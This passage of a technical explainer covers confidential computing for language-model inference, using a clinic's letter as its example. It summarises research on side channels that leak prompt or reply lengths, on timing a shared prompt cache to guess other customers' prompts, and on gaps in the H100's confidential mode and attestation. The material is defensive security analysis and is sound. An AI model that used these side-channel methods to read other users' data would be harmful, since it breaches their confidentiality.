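NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share the fast link between the processor and the GPU. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require sharing the link. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since the length of a prompt reveals much less than its words. But two cooperating programs can also use the shared counters as a covert channel, signaling to each other on purpose. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent 8,500 bits per second this way with a 1.5% error rate. At that speed, malicious software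 in one partition could pass the clinic's 9 kB letter to another in under 9 seconds, without using the network.

Customers who rent a whole GPU can still share hardware with others, because several GPUs in a server usually read and write main memory through the same memory controller. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a spy program on one GPU timed its reads of its own data in main memory. The reads slowed down, typically by tens of nanoseconds, when a program on another GPU wrote to many different pages of main memory.

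This was enough to infer the length of a language model's replies. When the researchers fixed the lengths in advance, the spy's estimates had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the model decided when to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures cover only the runs in which the spy could separate one request from the next. In tests on three larger models, it could do so in six of nine runs. The spy could also sometimes tell that a model had refused a request, because some models refuse in a sentence or two. This failed completely on Mistral-7B, because the model answered objectionable questions at full length.

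The attack works only if the victim writes to main memory steadily, as some services do when their model is too large for the GPU. It failed against an unmodified copy of vLLM, a standard program for running language models, which moved its KV cache to main memory in short bursts. In four configurations the spy did no better than chance. The experiments ran on a workstation and two servers, one of them rented, and the researchers again controlled both the spy and the victim.

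The operator can largely remove this leak by giving customers GPUs attached to different memory controllers. In one test, a victim slowed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds on the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds on a different one. Turning off the IOMMU, the unit that checks which memory each device may reach, also removed the signal on the workstation. But without that check, a device could read other programs' memory through DMA, which would be a far more serious leak.

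### Watching encrypted replies and timing shared caches

Someone watching the clinic's internet connection can learn about the model's replies without access to the server. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length, and AES-GCM produces ciphertext exactly as long as the plaintext, plus a fixed-size tag. Replies usually reach the clinic a token or a few tokens at a time, so the length of each encrypted message can reveal the length of the tokens in it.

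Suppose each word of the reply "Your son has asthma" is one token and travels in its own message. Counting the spaces, the tokens are 4, 4, 4 and 7 characters long, and the sizes of the encrypted messages differ exactly as these lengths do. The watcher can't conclude that the boy has asthma, because "Your son has eczema" produces the same sizes. But a 400-token summary gives the watcher 400 message sizes and the 399 time gaps between messages, and far fewer texts and subjects fit that whole sequence.

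Chen and colleagues list two attacks of this type in their comparison of earlier work. *What Was Your Prompt* uses the sequence of token lengths and can reveal information about both the query and the reply. *Whisper Leak* (2025), from Microsoft, adds message timing and infers the prompt's topic.

They also cite proposed defences against both attacks but no way to detect either, as one would expect when the attacker only listens. Padding every message to the same size, say 32 bytes for each of the 400 tokens, would increase the reply from about 1.8 kB to 12.8 kB, which is trivial for most connections. The timing is harder to hide, because the server would have to hold back tokens that are ready in order to send messages at a steady rate. The number of messages would still reveal the length of the reply unless the server added dummy ones. The clinic can check for padding by recording its own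 traffic and seeing whether message sizes vary with the words. Customers have no comparable test for most of the other leaks in this section.

A shared prompt cache creates a side channel because replies are faster when part of the prompt is already stored. An attacker needs only an ordinary account with the AI service to test guesses about other customers' prompts this way. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* and two similar attacks in Chen and colleagues' comparison rely on this. Some services also reuse stored passages from the middle of a prompt, and Song and colleagues cite an attack, SpliceLeak, that recovers private prompts by timing that reuse.

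OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, so an attacker has to guess that many correctly before the timing reveals anything. This protects the clinic well if the prompt starts with the letter, but much less if it starts with a thousand tokens of published instructions, because the attacker then has to guess only what follows.

The reliable defence is to keep a separate cache for each customer, which Microsoft says it does for different subscriptions on Azure. The provider can reuse less cached work this way, although each customer still benefits from its own repeated prompts. People within the clinic who share a subscription could still test guesses about one another's letters. Researchers have also proposed sharing only the less sensitive parts of a cache, but that requires a reliable way to identify them.

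### What dedicated hardware removes

The table shows which of these leaks would disappear if the clinic's requests ran on hardware that nobody else used at the same time.

| Leak | Own partition of a GPU | Own GPU | Own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover local memory | Probably removed | Removed | Removed |
| Memory fetches under sparse attention | Uncertain | Removed | Removed |
| Timing of a model's experts | Probably removed | Removed | Removed |
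| Page moves on the GH200 | Remains | Uncertain | Removed |
| Shared memory controller | Remains | Remains, unless the GPUs use different controllers | Removed |
| Timing of a shared prompt cache | Remains | Remains if other customers use the same model service | Removed |
| Sizes and timing of encrypted messages | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Sparse attention is uncertain in the first column because Chen and colleagues tested an undivided GPU, but earlier research that Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite found that MIG partitions share part of the hardware that translates memory addresses. The spy used this type of hardware to recover replies. The GH200 is uncertain in the second column because several GH200 modules in one machine may depend on the same driver.

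"Own" has to mean the clinic's own, not merely the AI provider's. A provider that rents whole servers runs no strangers' programs on them, which removes the first five leaks. But its customers may still share a prompt cache, so the clinic depends on the provider to keep them apart. A server that passes from one customer to another also needs wiping in between, and the clinic can't confirm from outside that the server was wiped or that no other customer is using it.

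## Data paths into and out of a confidential GPU

Even if the clinic shares the server with nobody, an operator still controls the host and can watch the PCIe bus. Premise 2 holds only if the system encrypts and checks everything that crosses these untrusted parts. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reverse-engineered the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to find out whether the system does this.

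NVIDIA publishes only general descriptions of this mode. Its diagrams name the security components without explaining what each one does, and its patents use wording broad enough to cover many designs. The researchers therefore added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, substituted modified copies of the libraries that its closed-source programs use, and read shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator would. For components inside the GPU, they watched the messages going in and out and compared them with the patents.

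The test server had eight H100s and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, but the software allowed only one GPU per confidential VM. The results therefore cover a single H100 with two driver versions, 550.54.15 and 570.86.15.

### How the letter reaches the GPU

Like the hypervisor, a GPU that tried to read a CVM's private memory would get only ciphertext, and the main processor also blocks the attempt. TDX and SEV-SNP let devices access only the pages that the CVM has marked as shared (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

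In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region, which the host cannot reach. The model does its calculations there. Once a compute engine accesses this region, the hardware stops that engine from accessing any memory outside it. A faulty program therefore can't simply copy data from the region to unprotected memory.

The letter must pass from one closed area to the other through the staging buffer, which both sides and the host can access. If each token number takes 4 bytes, the 2,000 numbers take 8,000 bytes. NVIDIA describes the transfer as follows.

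1. The driver software in the CVM encrypts the 8,000 bytes with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key that it shares with the GPU, and computes an integrity tag.
2. It copies the ciphertext and the tag to the staging buffer. The host can read both but doesn't have the key.
3. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches them over the PCIe bus by DMA.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, and the transfer fails if the host has changed anything.
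5. The copy engine decrypts the numbers into the protected region, where the model can use them.

The reply takes the opposite route, with the GPU encrypting and the CVM decrypting.

Each message encrypted with the same key needs a different initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that AES-GCM uses with the key to derive its secret stream. If two messages had the same key and IV, they would have the same stream. An operator could then combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the stream and get the difference between the plaintexts, so knowing one plaintext would be enough to read the other. Both ends therefore keep a counter and raise it after every message to keep the IVs different.

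The counter also blocks replays. If the host puts an old ciphertext back in the staging buffer, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the current counter, so the tag doesn't match and the transfer fails.

In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) warns that H100 transfers fail once the IVs are exhausted and advises customers to change keys often. If all 96 bits of the IV were used as a counter, exhausting it at a billion messages per second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Gu and colleagues found that several channels share one key while each keeps its own counter, so presumably part of each IV identifies the channel and only the rest is a counter.

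In August 2025, NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for the H100 could not change keys without restarting the CVM, and neither could its newer Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU mode. On the H100, running out of IVs crashes the program, which is better than continuing and reusing them.

### The GPU's security engines and their 44 keys

NVIDIA divides the security work among several engines, its name for small processors and hardware units inside the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the digital signatures on the GPU's firmware, its built-in control software. Without this check, the host could replace the firmware, because the driver puts it in unprotected memory before the GPU loads it.

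The GPU System Processor (GSP), the control processor, carries out management commands and establishes the keys with the driver. SEC2, the secure processor, sets up the protected region, produces the attestation report, wipes memory and checks the signatures on commands. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, while the copy engines can do both.

This account of the division of labour is partly guesswork. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but the company's patents assign those jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary. Still, outsiders can't examine how well a job is done if they can't determine which engine does it.

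The keys come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange between the driver in the CVM and the control processor. They send each other only public values and derive the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out. The host could still place itself between them and agree on a separate secret with each, so the CVM also has to confirm through attestation that the other party is a genuine GPU.

From the shared secret, both sides derive the same set of keys.

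| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Control calls (2), memory transfers (2), fault reports (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and commands from ordinary programs (2) and from the operating system's kernel (2), wiping commands (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 levels of privilege | 32 |
| Total | | 44 |

Using a separate key for each purpose prevents the host from passing off a message from one path as a message on another, because the integrity check would fail. A stolen key would expose only one path in one direction. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the hypervisor cannot access the keys and that the system destroys them when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

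### What the host can still read in the GPU's registers

The host normally manages a GPU by reading and writing its registers, small storage cells that hold settings and status. They appear to the main processor as a 16 MB range of memory addresses called BAR0. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks access to most of this range.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that read the whole window as 4,194,304 fields of 4 bytes each. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 0.02% (1,042 fields) still returned a value.

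The 99.78% figure somewhat overstates the firewall's effect, because only 7.94% of the fields, about 333,000, returned a value even in ordinary mode, with the firewall off. A better measure is the drop in readable fields from about 333,000 to 1,042, a reduction of 99.7%.

The remaining fields hold about 4 kB, too little to store much of a model's data. But the host can read them any number of times, and a field that changes with the GPU's workload could act as a side channel. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the fields mean, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why each must stay open.

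Nertney and Mandakolathur say that management tools can see only anonymous information about the card's health. They also say that full confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. But at least one readable register changes whenever a customer's program causes a memory fault, so it reveals more than the card's health.

The scan also tested only reads, so it doesn't show whether the host can still write to a register that reads as zero, or what such a write would do.

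### Six paths across the PCIe bus

Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | Protection | What the host can see or alter | How the researchers examined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control calls | Management commands to the GSP, and its replies | Contents encrypted and checked | Sees message headers and the layout of the queue; can alter the queue positions | Logged every call, decoded the commands and dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor |
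| Control-processor memory transfers | Small blocks of GPU memory | Contents encrypted and checked | Sees how long a transfer takes, which gives away large blocks | Timed 4,394 transfers during the life of one CVM |
| Fault reports | Records of invalid memory accesses | Contents encrypted and checked | Sees a pointer that moves with each new fault | Ran a program that caused faults on purpose |
| Unified memory | Commands that move data between main and GPU memory | Set-up commands signed; later commands and completion signals encrypted | Sees the set-up commands; can alter their queue and completion signals | Logged two drivers and reconstructed the sequence of steps |
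| Scrubbing | Commands that wipe freed GPU memory | Commands signed but not encrypted | Sees the commands; can alter the completion signals | Intercepted the signing function and traced its callers |
| CUDA | Prompts, replies, model weights and GPU programs | Unknown | Unknown | Logged the keys and the calls to an encryption library |

The control calls expose the most detail. The driver and the GSP exchange messages through two queues in shared memory, and only the body of each message is encrypted. The headers show each message's sequence number and block count, and an observer can often tell which command a message contains if it has more than one block.

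An attacker would first have to find the queues among the CVM's memory pages. A table in shared memory lists the locations of all the queues' parts, and its first entry is the table's own address. The attacker can therefore search for a page whose first 8 bytes are its own address. The researchers' CVMs had 64 GB of memory, or about 17 million pages of 4,096 bytes. If the other pages look random, as encrypted memory does, the chance of a false match is about one in a trillion (2^24 / 2^64).

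The host can also change the queue positions, which determine what each side reads next. Gu and colleagues conclude that this could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but they don't report doing so. If the GSP counts messages the way the copy engines do, a repeated or skipped message would fail its check, and the attack would cause only a crash. The researchers recommend encrypting the headers and positions as well as the messages.

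The timing leak in the GSP's memory transfers reveals much less. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the smaller range. The host can therefore infer roughly whether a block was large or small. Making every call take the same time, or adding random delays, would hide even that. Fault reports reveal still less, because faults are rare and their contents stay encrypted.

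Unified memory lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses and moves data between them automatically. In ordinary mode, the driver writes the commands for these moves to memory that both it and the GPU can access. In confidential mode, the driver cannot write to the GPU's protected region, and commands left in shared memory would be exposed to the host.

NVIDIA's driver first installs a small launcher inside the protected region. It sends signed commands to SEC2 that set up 16 launch channels, each with a partner channel that tracks its progress. To move data, the driver encrypts a list of commands and puts it in shared memory. A fixed instruction in the launch channel decrypts a second instruction, which decrypts the list and starts it on a copy engine.

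The initial set-up is the weak point because the queue that feeds commands to SEC2 is in shared memory without encryption or signatures. The host could therefore point SEC2 to a false list of commands, but SEC2 should reject them because commands must carry a valid signature. The set-up commands contain no secrets, so an attacker gains little by reading them.

Wiping GPU memory is meant to prevent leaks of leftover data like those LeftoverLocals exposed on other manufacturers' GPUs. The host cannot forge a wiping command, but it can forge the signal that the wipe has finished, because SEC2 cannot encrypt what it sends back. The driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data. Gu and colleagues don't report trying this. If only one CVM uses the GPU, the old data would most likely reach only that CVM's own programs, and a reset wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

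The researchers also found that the newer driver has two dedicated scrubbing keys, while the older driver reused a key from another path. One of the new keys is not used yet, and the researchers suggest that NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the commands with it.

### The path that carries the letter

The clinic's letter, the model's weights, the GPU programs and the reply all travel by the CUDA path. Gu and colleagues marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown because NVIDIA has not published the source code of the CUDA runtime library or the part of the driver that works with it. This closed software handles most of the work of moving data and launching programs, and logging in the kernel drivers can't detect that work.

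A test gave indirect evidence of encryption. A small program copied data to the GPU and ran a calculation there, while a modified version of the OpenSSL encryption library recorded every call made to it. The closed software fetched keys for SEC2 and the copy engines and used OpenSSL functions with them. This makes it very likely that CUDA encrypts some data, but it doesn't establish that CUDA encrypts all of it.

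The researchers list five kinds of data that need protection on this path: user data, program code, the arguments passed to each program, the settings for launching it, and the command queues. They call their account of how CUDA protects each of them "reasoned speculation".

Somebody with an H100 server could test part of this without the source code. Acting as the hostile operator, they would send the GPU distinctive text and search the shared memory and PCIe traffic for it. Gu and colleagues describe such a memory dump for the control calls but not for CUDA. If the text appeared, it would disprove NVIDIA's claim. Finding only ciphertext would support the claim for that driver version and type of transfer, but would not rule out subtler faults, such as a reused IV.

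Read strictly, premise 2 is false for the H100 the researchers tested, because headers, queue positions and completion signals cross the bus unprotected. The clinic mostly cares about a weaker claim, that the host cannot read or change the letter, the reply or the weights as they cross. Nothing in the study contradicts this claim, and none of the confirmed leaks contains any part of a prompt. But the support for the claim comes mainly from NVIDIA's own description, because the researchers could not examine the one path on which it depends.

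Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's Product Security Incident Response Team. They don't mention a reply or a fix in the paper or in the slides for their 2026 conference talk.

### Models that need several GPUs

The largest models do not fit in the single-GPU mode, so NVIDIA introduced Protected PCIe mode, which gives one CVM all eight GPUs in an H100 or H200 server and the four switches that connect them. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink without encryption. NVIDIA says it removed the encryption to improve performance. Traffic between the CVM and the GPUs still passes through staging buffers in encrypted form.

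The unencrypted links mainly expose the data to someone with physical access. All eight GPUs and the switches belong to the same CVM, so no other customer's machine uses them, and the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. But Gu and colleagues point out that someone who tapped the links or the switches could observe or alter the traffic. Nikolaou and colleagues' work on recovering prompts from a model's internal states suggests that an attacker who captured enough of this traffic could recover the clinic's letter.

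NVIDIA built encryption hardware into NVLink with its Blackwell generation. According to a reply in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, this hardware works at close to the link's full speed, so customers no longer have to give up encryption for performance.

The multi-GPU mode was documented before it reached customers. The August 2025 white paper describes up to eight Blackwell GPUs sharing one CVM over encrypted links, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allow only one Blackwell GPU per CVM and call this a temporary limitation. A customer in the forum thread found that NVLink didn't appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine, and a later post reports a working one with driver 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a more recent platform list a multi-GPU configuration for the B200, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI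 Security That Won't Slow You Down* adds the B300.

The clinic therefore needs to know the driver version and the mode, not only that the provider uses confidential Blackwell GPUs. Attestation can supply this kind of information.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Sources conflict on whether confidential GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips next to the GPU's processor, but that the newer B100 does. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, says that HBM stays in plaintext and that confidential computing encrypts the CPU's memory, the PCIe bus and, from the Blackwell generation on, NVLink.

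NVIDIA's documents support Tinfoil's account. In the August 2025 release notes, the entries for the H100 family and the B200 mention encryption only for transfers between the GPU and the CVM. Only the entry for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition states that the GPU also encrypts its traffic with "external video memory". The white paper says that the B200's multi-GPU mode adds encrypted NVLink, and doesn't mention encrypted HBM.

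This conclusion rests partly on what NVIDIA leaves out, because the company doesn't state outright that the B200's memory is unencrypted. But NVIDIA advertises memory encryption on another card and would be unlikely to omit it when describing a more expensive one. Tinfoil also has no commercial reason to understate the protection it sells.

The difference arises because HBM is in the same sealed package as the GPU, whereas the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips connected by wires that a probe can reach.

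In confidential mode, a GPU with HBM relies on access control to protect the data in its memory. A firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, but the data inside is in plaintext. If the firewall failed, an attacker could read that data, whereas an attacker who got past the access checks on a CVM's main memory would still find ciphertext.

### Giving the GPU direct access

Many of the leaks on the H100 occur because it needs staging buffers. NVIDIA designed its software for a GPU and a processor that share memory freely, so its engineers have had to find and protect each structure that now passes through an untrusted area. Gu and colleagues warn that engineers could easily miss one this way.

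Trusted I/O removes the staging buffer by letting an approved device read and write a CVM's private memory directly. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Before the CVM accepts the GPU, a trusted component on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision. Hardware at both ends of the PCIe link then encrypts the traffic and marks the packets that belong to the trusted connection. The IOMMU lets the GPU reach only the memory of CVMs that have accepted it.

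Message headers and queues could then stay in private memory, hidden from the host, and the main processor would no longer have to encrypt each transfer in software. But the CVM would have to trust the GPU more, because a compromised GPU with direct access might read other parts of the CVM's memory, while staging buffers limit it to the data the CVM shares. TDX Connect therefore counts the device as part of the CVM's trusted computing base.

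Trusted I/O needs support from the main processor, the GPU, the firmware and drivers of both, and any PCIe switch between them. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of it, but the notes for driver 590, which Gu and colleagues cite, list only staging buffers for both the H100 generation and Blackwell. As with NVLink encryption, the chip had the feature before customers could use it. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication, with more to follow in later versions.

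NVIDIA's third generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system forms a single security domain out of 72 GPUs, 36 main processors and the links between them. It also says the system protects GPU memory, but doesn't specify whether by encryption or access control. The study of the H100 is not evidence of how well Rubin does any of this, because the hardware and much of the software have changed.

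The table summarizes the protection by generation. "Staging buffer" means that the traffic crosses the PCIe bus as ciphertext by that route.

| Hardware and mode | Between CVM and GPU | Between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, one GPU | Staging buffer | Does not apply | Plaintext, inside the chip package |
| H100 or H200, eight GPUs in Protected PCIe mode | Staging buffer | Plaintext | Plaintext, inside the chip package |
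| B200, up to eight GPUs | Staging buffer; trusted I/O to follow | Encrypted, with recent drivers | Plaintext, inside the chip package, as far as NVIDIA's documents show |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, one GPU | Staging buffer | Does not apply | Encrypted, in separate chips |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA | Protected, according to NVIDIA; method not stated |

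NVIDIA has also begun to offer protection without a virtual machine. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that the company launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. It lets developers of advanced models run them on other companies' dedicated servers while keeping the models and data secret from those companies. NVIDIA says the developers operate and verify the environment themselves.

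This helps an AI company that doesn't trust the owner of the building, but it does less for the clinic. The clinic wanted to shut out the machine's operator, and the AI company now fills much of that role. Encrypted links keep the letter from the building's owner, but whether they also keep it from the AI company's staff depends on the software at the end of those links and on what evidence the clinic can get about that software.

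## What an attestation report proves

An attestation report can give the clinic evidence for premise 3, that the hardware is genuine and loaded known software. The strength of that evidence depends on how the chip produces the report and how the clinic checks it.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and stores the hash where the next stage can't change it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, stresses this last condition. Without it, a tampered bootloader could replace its own hash with that of the genuine one.

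Processors enforce the condition with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To record a component, the processor computes

new value = H(old value, hash of the component),

where H is a hash function. If the operator loads a tampered kernel, the register takes on a wrong value. To get back to the right one, the operator would have to find an input that hashes to it, which nobody can do in practice.

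Intel's TDX takes one measurement of a virtual machine's initial contents and provides four registers for measurements of what loads afterwards. The attestation report contains all five values, and certificates link its signature to Intel. AMD's SEV-SNP produces a similar report with a single launch measurement. The processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip.

The GPU uses both measured boot and secure boot, which checks the firmware's signature. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, adds that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware from when it loads until the next reset.

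NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the device identity key, into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key pair by mixing the secret burned into it with measurements of its firmware, and the device identity key signs a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to that GPU. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key, which the old certificate would not match.

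Five certificates connect the report to NVIDIA. The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking the report, and the device identity certificate identifies the individual chip. The other three are for the provisioner (the NVIDIA authority that certifies chips), the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from the driver, but it replaces the root certificate with its own copy because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a complete false chain.

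The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This check matters more than it does for websites, whose certificates expire after a limited time. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the report's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so a verifier that skipped the revocation check could accept a GPU with a stolen key indefinitely. The service's response includes a random value from the verifier's request, because the host carries the network traffic and could otherwise replay an old "good" response.

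The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is firmware stored on the card. For each version, NVIDIA publishes a signed file of reference values, the hashes that the GPU should report. The verifier downloads the two files, checks their signatures and compares the records with the reference values. If any record differs, the GPU fails the check. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

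The reference file for the "driver" is easy to misunderstand. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a customer reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they modified NVIDIA's kernel driver and loaded it. A reply explained that the report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the kernel driver itself.

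This is a serious gap if the clinic checks only the GPU's report, because a tampered driver could leak the keys it negotiates with the GPU. The processor's report has to cover the driver, as part of the software in the CVM. Intel also describes checking the GPU alone as incomplete.

### Who checks the report

Birkholz and colleagues separate the roles in attestation. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce reliable evidence, and a reference value provider publishes the expected measurements.

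| Role | When NVIDIA's service checks the GPU | When the customer checks the GPU locally |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The CVM and the GPU | The CVM and the GPU |
| Verifier of the GPU | NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service | Software that the customer runs |
| Relying party | The clinic, or a service that holds keys | The clinic, or a service that holds keys |
| Endorser of the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
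| Reference values for the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes an arrangement in which the customer's software compares the values but still relies on NVIDIA's services for reference values and revocation. *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* describes the alternative, in which NVIDIA's remote service does the comparison. Whether this is the most secure option is debatable, because a customer who checks locally doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's service to return an honest verdict, although NVIDIA could still publish bad reference values. The remote service does make customers less likely to make a mistake in the checking.

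The processor's evidence needs to be verified too. Intel offers a combined check in which its own service verifies the TDX evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and puts NVIDIA's signed result inside an Intel token. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, an article by employees of both companies, recommends this route because the application makes only one request, but Intel can't issue a token when NVIDIA's service is down. Intel's optional local GPU verifier reduces that dependence but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation status.

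Gu and colleagues describe a local verifier that runs inside the CVM, the machine being examined. The clinic can rely on its result only if the processor's report first shows that the CVM is running a genuine copy of the verifier.

The result can reach the clinic in two ways. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any customer who asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its raw evidence to the clinic, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model suits a service with thousands of small customers, because each customer's software has to check only one signature and a policy. The background-check model lets the clinic choose the verifier.

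### A fresh report and a connection that ends in the right place

An operator could save a good report, replace the software and show customers the old report. To guard against this, the customer usually sends a random number, called a challenge or nonce, which the chip includes in the signed report. The report can also identify the encryption key for the customer's connection.

1. The clinic's computer sends a random 32-byte challenge.
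2. The software in the CVM creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. It hashes the public key together with the challenge and asks the processor for a report that includes this hash.
4. It requests a report from the GPU with a challenge as well.
5. The clinic's computer checks both reports, recomputes the hash from the public key it received and compares the two hashes.
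6. Only then does it use the public key to set up the encryption for the letter.

A 32-byte challenge has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible values. If an operator had a trillion saved reports, the chance that one of them matched a new challenge would be about 1 in 10^65.

Steps 3 and 5 stop the operator from inserting itself into the connection. If the gateway replaced the public key with its own, the clinic would compute a different hash. The operator could put its own key in a report from another CVM only by running different software there, which would change the measurements. The gateway, which could read the letter on the ordinary server, can now only pass on ciphertext.

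The challenge has to be unpredictable, and the clinic has to check it for every new connection. In the passport model, the result may not include the clinic's own challenge, in which case the clinic depends on an expiry time. Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds. Time stamps need a clock that the operator can't change, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that for many TEEs the only clock is outside the TEE.

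A challenge shows when the chip signed the report, but the measurements in it may be much older. If the machine started in March and the clinic sends a challenge in June, the fresh signature covers hashes from March. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still accurate.

### The GPU's keys come before its report

Published accounts of the H100 differ on whether the CVM and the GPU agree on their session keys before or after attestation. NVIDIA's documentation puts key agreement first. The table of contents of Nertney's white paper lists "Secure Session Establishment" before "Attesting the GPU", and an article in ACM Queue gives the order as measured boot, encrypted session with the driver, then attestation report.

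The forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots* explains that the driver encrypts every boot command after the session is set up with the session keys, so the GPU can't finish starting without them. SPDM is the protocol that sets up the session, and GSP-RM is the main firmware of the GPU's control processor. Once the GPU has started, the verifier uses SPDM to authenticate it and assess its measurements. Gu and colleagues found the same sequence in the driver's code.

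The CVM therefore briefly has an encrypted channel to a GPU whose firmware nobody has checked. This is safe as long as the CVM sends only start-up commands over the channel. The existence of the keys doesn't show that the GPU passed, so sending the letter or the model's weights before the verdict would be a mistake.

### Releasing keys only after a pass

An attestation report offers no protection unless someone checks it. Attestation-gated key release makes the check hard to skip, because a service releases a decryption key only to a machine that passes. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that installs an encrypted machine-learning model on its customers' devices and releases the key to devices that pass. In the design by Yeluri and colleagues, the service releases the key only after both the processor and the GPU have passed, and the application exits if no key arrives.

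Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the steps for a company that licenses its model to a customer. The company gives the customer the encrypted weights. It gives the key, and a policy naming the permitted program, to a key service that runs in a CVM. The customer's server requests the key and sends its attestation. If the attestation fits the policy, the service sends the key, and the server decrypts the weights in protected memory. The service withholds the key if the customer runs a different program or starts the permitted one with different settings.

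Confidential AI had difficulty with this because its servers run Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops packaged programs called containers. The attestation covers what the machine loaded at launch, but Kubernetes starts the containers later. Two programs on the same machine would therefore have the same attestation, and one could collect the other's key, so the company had to create a separate identity for each program. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the problem would affect any service that measures a whole machine and then runs several programs on it.

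Key release protects the model's owner from whoever runs the servers. It protects the clinic less, because an AI provider that runs its own model already has the weights and can set any key release policy it likes. The clinic can better protect its letter by having its computer encrypt the letter only to machines that have passed attestation.

### The clinic's checks

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items in the detailed result for each GPU. The clinic's software would combine the important ones with items from the processor's report.

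| Check | Result that passes | What a failure could mean | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Both chains lead to the manufacturers' roots | The device is an imitation, or someone altered the report | Stop |
| Revocation | "Good" for every certificate | The manufacturer has withdrawn a certificate, for example after a key leaked | Stop |
| Challenge | Same as the one sent | The operator is replaying an old report, or two requests got mixed up | Send a new challenge; stop if it fails again |
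| GPU firmware | All measurements match | The firmware is unknown: someone tampered with it, or its version doesn't fit the reference file | Withhold the letter until the provider explains |
| Debug mode, CVM and GPU | Disabled on both | The operator may be able to look inside, whatever software is running | Stop |
| Hash of the CVM's software | Same as the published release | The provider updated its software without publishing the new hash, or is running a program that copies letters | Withhold the letter until the provider publishes and explains the release |
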